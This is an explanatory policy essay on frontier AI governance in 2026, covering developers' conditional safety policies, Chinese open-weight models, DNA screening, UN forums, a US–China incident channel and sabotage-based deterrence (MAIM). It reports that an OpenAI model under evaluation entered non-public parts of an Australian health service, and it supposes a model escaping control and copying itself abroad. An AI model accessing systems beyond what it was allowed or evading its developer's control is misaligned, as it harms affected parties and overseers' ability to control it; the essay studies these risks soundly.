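Anthropic has changed its policy more. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever competitors did, and to pause development if it could not. Even then, according to Mengesha (2026) in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without those safeguards.

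In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. An executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead, according to Semafor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company still listed as current on 2 December, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but promises to try to stay in line with them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

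Anthropic commits to the strictest measures only once it is confident that competitors have matched them, whereas OpenAI keeps its stricter safeguards until it can confirm that a competitor has fallen short. If Anthropic counts Chinese developers as relevant competitors, doubt about one laboratory in Beijing could be enough to release it from that commitment. Under its own plans, Anthropic would still maintain a minimum set of measures, including its current protections against help with chemical and biological weapons.

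### How the least careful bloc could set the standard

Suppose an American company finds that its new model can write powerful cyberattacks, and restricts access to it. Five months later a Chinese company publishes a model that is nearly as good, and users soon remove its safeguards. The American company's restrictions now prevent fewer attacks but still drive customers away. The company confirms the Chinese release, concludes that relaxing its own rules would add little risk, and announces the change. It can easily keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, which barely exist.

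Other American companies can then make the same argument, pointing to either model. California's law would not necessarily stop them, since they would be following their published frameworks. The Chinese company would have had this effect without winning an argument about standards, and perhaps without intending to influence anyone. Nobody can take back a published model, so the justification for weaker safeguards would remain even after the Chinese company became more careful.

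The risk calculation behind such a decision can be written out. Let a model's usefulness to an attacker be its capability *c* multiplied by the share of harmful requests that get past its safeguards, 1 − *s*. If the attacker can already use an open model of capability *c*ₒ with no safeguards, a closed model of capability *c* gives them nothing better as long as

*s* ≥ 1 − *c*ₒ/*c*

If the open model is 80% as capable as the closed one, the closed model's safeguards need to stop only 20% of harmful requests, compared with 50% if the open model is half as capable. A larger lead therefore requires stronger safeguards, and they look unnecessary once a competitor catches up.

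The formula assumes that every attacker finds and uses the most helpful model, but many would not bother. If 100 people would misuse a chatbot that let them, and only ten of them could rent chips and run a model with its safeguards removed, the closed model's safeguards would still stop the other 90. A developer that compares only the best available models would miss most of the harm its safeguards prevent.

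So far the two companies have mostly moved in the other direction. In August OpenAI paused two weeks of training, kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold, and said it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the company's Astra model as its first with "Critical" cyberattack capability and required stronger safeguards. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Anthropic's July policy says that the situation the company fears, in which a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, had not yet arisen. But both companies acted after serious incidents and under heavy public scrutiny, so their behaviour in 2026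 may not predict what they would do after losing customers to a less careful competitor.

Anthropic defends conditional commitments by arguing that a company that stops alone may make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose influence and the means to do safety research. This is a serious argument, although the companies that make it also profit from continuing. A promise that nobody expects a company to keep under pressure is worth little, and outsiders can at least learn from a published condition when to expect a change.

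Conditions can also encourage more caution. Under its policy, Anthropic would tighten its commitments if others did the same, which gives a government trying to organise an agreement a starting point. Mengesha proposes that companies file plans for particular emergencies with a public registry and lose a bond if they fail to act. A national registry could show whether several companies would relax their safeguards in response to the same release. It could not collect a bond from a foreign developer, but any developer could publish its plans.

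A conditional policy may let a developer lower its safeguards for users, but in a divided world the developer still needs expensive security against theft. For models at its highest capability levels, Anthropic recommends that developers protect against the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime. China and the United States are not in such a regime together. If they were, each could relax some of its protection against the other.

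### What still works on a foreign model

The rules of a large market sometimes spread abroad. A manufacturer that wants European customers often finds it cheaper to make one product to European standards than to make two versions, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. AI companies do something similar with safety documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its safety framework under California's law and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU's code of practice.

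This pressure depends on the developer having something to lose. Moonshot has no licence fees to lose from a company that has never paid them. But Chinese developers are beginning to charge, and the House report notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. As a Chinese company earns more from foreign customers, a foreign regulator can demand more in return for access to them.

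Governments can also regulate the businesses that use Chinese models. According to a CNBC report reposted by Slashdot, American companies could still use these models in July, although some government departments had banned them. The House chairmen recommend excluding Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would have revealed the origin of Composer 2 much earlier. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme. An American alternative might win back customers, but if it were as capable and as easy to modify, it would help attackers just as much.

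China's domestic rules give foreigners weaker protection. They give developers experience with testing and registration, but many of the required tests concern political content, and an overseas user can remove whatever restrictions come with the model. Beijing could do far more by controlling which models its companies publish. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, which the committee sees as a danger for American businesses that depend on them. Such a restriction would also be one of the few safety measures that could stop dangerous open-weight models at their source, and China could adopt it for its own reasons without any agreement.

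Some defences do not depend on who made the model. If a bank has repaired a software flaw, an attack on that flaw fails whether the attacker used a Chinese model, an American one or none. Britain's cyber centre said the recent attacks were faster and cheaper but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses the term "defender's window" for the temporary advantage that AI now gives defenders.

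That window lasts about five months, judging by Mythos Preview and the Zhipu model. A browser maker that updates its users' software automatically can fix a flaw in that time. A hospital with old equipment and no security staff may not be able to, so public money for repairs would probably protect it more than another rule for frontier developers.

Biological weapons have another point of control, because someone who uses AI to design a dangerous virus or toxin still has to obtain its DNA, often from a company that makes it to order. Many of these companies check who the customer is and compare orders with known dangerous sequences. This screening works equally well whichever bloc's model produced the design, but it has to keep up with what the models can design. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) reports that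 screening software missed many sequences for dangerous proteins that had been redesigned with AI. After updates, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work.

DNA screening requires broad coverage of DNA suppliers, but not a dominant AI power. If companies with 80% of the market screen their orders, an attacker can look for a supplier among the other 20%. The suppliers' main voluntary association already includes American and Chinese companies, and its members can keep screening while their governments disagree about AI. Laboratory machines that make DNA also need built-in checks, because their users don't have to order from a supplier.

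## Global forums and the US–China talks of 2026

Unlike DNA screening, limits on frontier models need the cooperation of the governments that host the developers. Diplomats have sought that cooperation in global forums, where nearly every country has a seat, and in direct talks between Washington and Beijing. The forums have mostly produced reports and declarations. The direct talks led to a September 2026 agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither government has explained how it will work.

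### A world agency for AI

In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee AI systems above some level of capability or computing power. It could inspect these systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they released their models.

The IAEA is an awkward model for an AI agency because it mostly inspects countries that have no nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises choose which of their civilian plants to open to inspectors, and they exclude their weapons from inspection. An AI agency that worked the same way would mostly inspect countries with little AI computing power, since the United States and China have most of the world's supply.

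A useful agency would have to start with the two strongest powers, the United States and China. Both would have to declare their chips, let foreign officials into company laboratories, and lend the agency engineers skilled enough to understand what they found there. They would also have to accept its verdicts voluntarily. The IAEA's board can refer a violator to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto any action against themselves there. An agency could not get the two to agree on limits, but if they had already agreed, they might trust its inspectors more than each other's.

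A UN advisory body considered an AI agency in 2024 but did not recommend creating one for the time being. It proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the General Assembly created both in 2025.

### The UN bodies and the summits

The UN panel has 40 members, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. In their first report, the members warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it. But they made no policy recommendations. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings account of the year's meetings, that Bengio and Ressa thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence.

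The panel presented its report in July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI themselves) first. Most other groups put safety first. A forum that gives every government an equal voice will therefore probably spend much of its time on access to AI, which most of them lack, rather than on catastrophic risks.

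A separate series of summits has produced declarations that gained signatories as they moved away from catastrophic risk. At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. China did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul in May 2024, though the Chinese company Zhipu joined 15 others in promising to publish safety frameworks. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Both were among the more than 80 countries that endorsed a voluntary declaration in New Delhi in February 2026.

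| Meeting in 2026 | Who took part | Who signed what | Who was absent or held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February | Governments and companies from both blocs | More than 80 countries, including the US and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration | The American delegation rejected global governance of AI |
| G7, Évian, June | G7 leaders, five partner countries and heads of AI companies | G7 leaders adopted nine declarations, one on children's safety online | China is not a member |
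| Pax Silica, Washington, June | The American-led supply-chain group and affiliates | 35 countries signed a statement on AI opportunity | China is outside the group |
| Global Dialogue, Geneva, July | All 193 UN members | No binding agreement | The US sent a White House adviser to speak, not a minister |
| World AI Conference, Shanghai, July | More than 1,400 guests, by the organisers' count | 29 countries signed an agreement to found a new organisation | No Western country signed, and few African ones did |

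The new organisation in the last row is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and it will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a way to help other countries build their own AI, in contrast to an exclusive club. The experts Brookings gathered on 23 July noted that few of the signatories were high-level and said the launch was more about optics than commitments. They thought China had done more for other countries by releasing open models.

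The views that Tanner and colleagues report from those unnamed experts are informed opinion rather than research findings. The experts saw some agreement on what the risks are, helped by the UN panel's report and the separate International AI Safety Report. They wanted more independent evaluators than the government institutes can provide. They doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve anything of substance unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on a specific problem, such as how to respond to incidents with open-weight models. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions. It may have little time to take on that role, because the Global Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

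### Talks between Washington and Beijing, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about chip controls. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the two sides sent mismatched delegations. China's foreign ministry sent its department for North America and Oceania to lead, with support from technical agencies, and treated the talks largely as a way to steady relations. The American delegation, led by the White House National Security Council and the State Department, concentrated on security risks.

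The talks helped produce one result. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The pledge did not require either side to give up anything it wanted to keep, and it did not define human control or provide for inspections. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has since proposed extending it to Britain, France and Russia. He also wants more detailed rules, because he considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

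The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May, and China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that they had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Trump sounded doubtful in a television interview, saying it was hard to agree on guardrails with a country while competing against it. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was keener, with the narrower aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state groups. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, but they took four months to begin.

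Meanwhile, relations over AI got worse. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. China called the accusation groundless. Bessent still met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Xi visited Washington that week, and by the end of his visit on 25 September the two presidents had approved a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

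### Two versions of the same agreement

Each government published its own account of the Washington agreement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American wording, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
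| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese accounts are otherwise so close that officials probably negotiated a common draft. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House added that both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. China's list of outcomes does not mention this agreement and keeps the term "artificial intelligence". When Bessent later spoke in New York of a dialogue on superintelligence, the Xinhua report *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) changed the term to "artificial intelligence".

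So far the difference is mainly in wording, since Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. But most researchers use the word much more narrowly, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary model could later argue that the accident was not an "SI incident".

The difference over the agenda was more important. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, but China's list mentions neither. The United States could not offer much on testing anyway, because an executive order of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days with a new model only if the developer agrees, and rules out compulsory licensing.

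### The exchange due in November

On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the next round of talks would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026), in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应*. She did not name the department. By 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific summit opened in Shenzhen, neither government had announced a date (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

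Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said at the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could hold the technology back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails. However, BigGo mostly repackages other outlets' news, and neither government is known to have published any such guardrails. The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies also took effect on 19 November.

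It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange. On 24 November, the Chinese magazine Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) on what the dialogue should discuss next. The caption above it still gave November as the date. If the officials met in the last week of the month, they did not publicise any result. The White House could count the presidents' own conversation as the promised exchange, but that would not have settled the practical questions about the channel, which people who understand computer networks would need several days to work through.

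### How an incident channel would work

Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that Bessent has described the channel as a way for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. Neither government has announced what counts as a serious incident, who would receive an alert or what should happen afterwards.

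A recent accident suggests what the channel might be for. OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. As a close American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack.

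Suppose the model had entered a Chinese health ministry's database instead. Chinese defenders would see an intrusion from American data centres and could not tell whether it was a runaway test or an American intelligence operation. OpenAI would have to notice what its model had done and tell the US government. An American official would then call a Chinese counterpart to give the time of the intrusion, the network addresses involved and a list of what the model had reached, and to confirm that it had stopped. The Chinese side could check this against its own records before deciding how to respond.

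#### What counts

The best threshold for reporting an incident depends on what the two governments want from the channel. To avoid a crisis, they need to report anything the other side could mistake for an attack, even if it did no damage. To learn how AI systems fail, they would also have to report near misses and domestic accidents, which would reveal much more about their laboratories. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to notify each other and no common idea of how to respond.

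Open-weight models make it harder to decide which country should report an incident. If a criminal in a third country modifies a Moonshot AI model and uses it against an American bank, Moonshot AI may learn of the attack from the news. Bessent's phrase about each country's own models would seem to make China responsible for reporting the attack, but Beijing would know less about it than the bank would.

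#### Who calls

The developer is usually the first to know about an incident, but neither government has given companies a role in the channel. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, considers their absence a serious gap. New York's and California's laws give companies days to report, which is too slow for an emergency. Each government would need to require companies to report possible cross-border incidents within about an hour, to an office staffed at night.

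A hotline also does not ensure that anyone will answer. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. Chinese leaders may prefer to agree on a position before anyone speaks for them, and refusing contact is also a way to show anger. Sun Chenghao suggests naming contact points and agreeing on classes of incident in advance, which would at least reduce the delay after accidents that neither side wants to escalate.

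#### Whether the other side believes it

A government that had been caught spying might also call it an accident. The value of a call therefore depends on how often the caller tells the truth:

odds of an accident after a call = odds before × (chance of a call after an accident ÷ chance of a call after an attack)

Suppose Chinese officials initially think there is a 25% chance that the intrusion was an accident. They expect the United States to call to report 80% of real accidents, and to call to pass off 20% of its deliberate attacks as accidents. A call would then multiply the odds of an accident by four, from 1:3 to 4:3, raising the chance to 57%. If they thought the Americans were equally likely to call in both cases, a call would not change their estimate.

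These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the danger of setting up a channel and then neglecting it. Once Chinese officials expect a call after an accident, silence becomes evidence of an attack. In the same example, if no call comes, the chance that the incident was an accident falls from 25% to about 8%. If an American company took three days to report its own mistake, the two governments could end up closer to a confrontation than if they had no channel.

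#### Why a government might stay silent

Reporting an incident has costs. It embarrasses the government and the company, and may show the other side how capable an unreleased model is. As with any unrepaired flaw, a full description could also help attackers. Suppose that C is the cost of disclosure, M is the harm if the other side discovers the incident by itself and assumes the worst, and q is the chance that it does discover it. A government concerned only with its own interests will call if

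q × M > C

If M is 10 and C is 2, a country will call when the chance of discovery is above 20%. An accident that stays inside one company's network has almost no chance of discovery, so the other country will probably never hear of it. The channel would mostly carry news of incidents that the other side was likely to notice anyway. That would still help prevent a crisis, but it would help safety research much less, because researchers could learn a lot from the accidents that nobody else saw.

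### What the channel can do without a dominant power

The incident channel needs almost none of the conditions that other safety strategies depend on. Neither side has to control the other's chips or be ahead of it, and the side that receives a warning can check part of it against its own network records. Like the 1963 hotline, the channel requires neither country to give anything up. Sun Chenghao argues for it on the grounds that the two sides only have to recognise shared vulnerabilities and do not need to trust each other first.

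His colleague Xiao Qian considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow cooperation, such as joint exercises and technical exchanges on safety testing. As a next step, a joint exercise would take few resources. If officials in both capitals rehearsed the health-database case, they would soon find out whether they had the right contact numbers and whether they meant the same thing by "serious". The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan would also start small, by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that.

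Chinese experts set conditions for cooperation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants both sides to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not accept "being folded passively into" review frameworks defined by the United States alone. She also worries that security could become a pretext for restricting open-source models and scientific exchange. Her concern is reasonable from China's point of view, because several American proposals would impose such restrictions. An incident report about a Chinese open-weight model would therefore be politically awkward for Beijing, since American officials could use it to argue for a ban.

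American officials have lowered expectations too. Bessent told a New York audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Harjani expects the competition itself to change little, because companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage.

Harjani is probably right, because a warning through the channel would come only after an accident had happened. The channel gives neither government a way to stop the other from training a dangerous model, or to make it report one. If a model escaped its developer's control and copied itself onto computers in many countries, an early call would give defenders elsewhere more time, but that would help only if they could find and remove the copies. Staff who had handled a few small incidents together might later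 be able to discuss inspections or a negotiated pause. That depends on both governments keeping the same people in place and using the channel even when the news is embarrassing.

### Countries outside both camps

Other countries have been more successful at running meetings than at changing what the United States and China do. Britain, South Korea, France and India hosted the summits, and diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired the UN dialogue. In July, President Paul Kagame of Rwanda helped launch a commission of about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its first priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline, so it will not do much about frontier models.

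China courts these countries by arguing that everyone should have a say. Its foreign ministry said in September that the UN should play the central role in AI governance, and in November, after the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, it criticised closed and exclusive circles. Not all Chinese experts agree. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank in Beijing, argues that only China and the United States can lead the world towards effective governance, while Cai warns against a closed club of technological powers. A UN majority would have limited power over developers in any case, just as the majority that signed the 2012 telecommunications treaty had little power over internet names.

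Some partners of the United States want reassurance more than a vote. Tanner and colleagues report that many signatories of the Pax Silica declaration are asking whether they will keep access to American frontier models, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Several companies are turning to Chinese models or using both Chinese and American ones. A government whose companies can switch suppliers has some bargaining power with both blocs, but it is more likely to use that power to get cheaper access than stricter safety rules.

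Countries outside the two camps have a stronger claim on incident reporting. The accident that OpenAI disclosed happened in Australia, which would not have received a warning through a channel between Washington and Beijing. G7 leaders discussed incident sharing at Évian, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already has a system for classifying AI incidents. If middle powers required developers to use that system to report accidents on their territory, these countries would learn about incidents that neither Washington nor Beijing had chosen to mention. They could also enforce the rule against any company with customers or offices there, whichever bloc it came from.

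## Deterring a rival's AI project by the threat of sabotage

In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way for rivals to stop each other from building dangerous AI, which an incident channel cannot do. Each power would threaten to sabotage any project that might give the other a decisive lead. If both believed the threat, neither would start such a project.

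Deterring a rival's AI project by threatening to sabotage it is known as mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. The strategy assumes that states are rivals, so it doesn't need a dominant coalition or, in its simplest form, a treaty.

### How the threat should work

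Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, like Katzke and Futerman, expect states to act against a rival's superintelligence project before it is finished, either because they fear the rival will dominate them or because they fear it will lose control of the AI. States could escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. Starting with the mildest response gives the rival a chance to stop.

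The main red line in Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) is an "intelligence recursion", which they define as "fully autonomous AI research and development". An example would be thousands of AI systems designing their successors with almost no human involvement.

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that powerful states will threaten each other's AI projects whether or not anyone adopts the strategy. It recommends making those threats less dangerous by discussing red lines, building data centres away from cities and leaving them open to sabotage. This can prevent a race only if governments recognise the danger, can see and disable a rival's project, make their threat believable and keep the response limited.

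### Whether leaders would see the danger

A government will risk a conflict over AI only if it thinks a rival's AI could subjugate or destroy it. In a review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Delaney also notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction have little reason to attack anyone over it.

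The size of the gap between two countries' AI matters more than which country crosses a threshold first. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the gap would become decisive, because China was only about six months behind in 2025 and could probably steal American models. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short lead could grow very large once AI does the research by itself. If automation made progress ten times as fast, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress at the earlier pace. Whether automation would speed up research that much is uncertain.

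Warning leaders about the danger could also make war more likely. The newsletter Import AI calls this a trap. It cites a RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which found that the odds of an attack depend on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. For deterrence to work, leaders must believe in powerful AI, but not so firmly that they attack at the first sign of a rival's progress.

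### Seeing a bid in time

A government can find a rival's large data centres without learning how good the research inside is. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to progress because a new algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason. Arnold adds that spies who get close enough to watch a project can also steal from it, so the rival may treat even defensive spying as part of the race.

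Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that there will be a clear moment to act. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. The human share of AI research could keep shrinking without there being a day when the research clearly became autonomous.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model can do, and that they can improve it considerably after training. It also warns that a recursion might move too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence.

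They also argue that a red line can deter without being precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands an exact threshold. But a country knows when it has suffered a blackout, whereas an autonomous research project may look from outside like any other work in a data centre.

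Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors say the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat. The threat could still gradually push rivals towards inspections, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope, but governments would have much poorer information in the early years.

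### How often an alarm would be real

Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of making a real bid for dominance in any given year. The watching state detects 80% of real bids, but in a year without one it has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm. Over 1,000 such years, the state would detect 40 of the 50 real bids and raise 95 false alarms in the other 950 years. Only 40 of its 135 alarms, about 30%, would be real.

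In general, if *b* is the chance of a bid, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

P = *bd* ÷ [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

| Chance of a real bid | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 68% |

Whether to act on an alarm also depends on the stakes. Let L be the loss if a real bid succeeds, *e* the chance that sabotage stops it, and C the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile if

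P × *e* × L > C

If an attack would do a fifth as much harm as losing the race and has a 50% chance of working, it is justified only when P, the probability that the rival's project is a bid for dominance, is above 40%. A government should then hold back after an alarm that puts P at 30%, but attack if better intelligence raises it to 68%. If the government fears domination twice as much, the harm from an attack is only a tenth of the harm from losing, and the threshold falls to 20%. It would then attack after the 30% alarm, even though seven out of ten such attacks would hit a project that was not a bid for dominance.

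A second, independent alarm of the same quality would raise the chance from 30% to 77%, so waiting for one can be very valuable. But two reports often rely on the same mistaken source, and a government that expects a recursion to take weeks may think it can't wait. The calculation also supports starting low on the escalation ladder. A covert response that carries a loss of L/50 and has a 20% chance of working is worthwhile once P is above 10%.

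Alarms would become less reliable if the threat worked. If it deterred most bids, so that the chance of one fell to 1% a year, only 7% of alarms would be real, and a sensible government would ignore most of them. The rival could then reasonably doubt that anyone would act on a real alarm. Even if neither side ever made a bid, two states watching each other with these false-alarm rates would have an 88% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years.

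### Stopping a project or only delaying it

Hendrycks and Khoja think states could sabotage today's leading projects. The data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is poor, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a developer would rather spend on research.

MIRI expects sabotage to slow a project but not end it. Developers can restart from an earlier copy of a model, and an attack would probably reach only part of their hardware. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of its potential targets. In the strategy games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing. Root (2026) gets a similar result from a simple two-player model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path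 to Artificial General Intelligence*. In this model, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both carry out sabotage and the threat of it deters neither.

Sabotage that only delays a rival's AI project may still be enough to prevent domination. If it delayed an American project by seven months and China lost no time, a seven-month American lead would disappear. But if both projects lost the same amount of time, the gap would stay the same, and each government would have a new grievance.

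In a RAND commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a state might pursue its AI project despite the threat of sabotage, because giving up the project would also mean losing it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by doing so. These are real drawbacks, but they may seem small to a government that expects either to win the race or to be dominated.

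### Whether the threat is believable and stays limited

Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Smaller attacks also carry risks. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. It says an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

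Delaney gives a 60% chance that China, if it expected to lose nearly all its power, would attack in ways that delayed American AI by at least six months. Delaney then gives another 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these by the 70% chance that China would see the danger gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

These are one analyst's judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that a government relying on MAIM to slow a race would probably be disappointed, even if it accepted much of the argument.

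A limited response is hardest to maintain if the early steps of escalation fail. MIRI expects that states would need to threaten targets outside AI, because delay alone would not outweigh the prize of world dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile threats would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. Data centres also serve banks and hospitals, so an attack meant for a research project could do much wider damage. In a strategy game covered in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes resorted to military action.

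### Compared with nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | The attacker's cities and forces | The rival's AI project, then possibly other targets |
| When it would act | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival finishes its project |
| What would trigger it | A launch that sensors can usually detect | A judgement about research progress |
| Whether the target could trace it | Usually | Perhaps not |
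| What keeps the balance | Weapons that survive a first strike | AI projects that remain open to attack |

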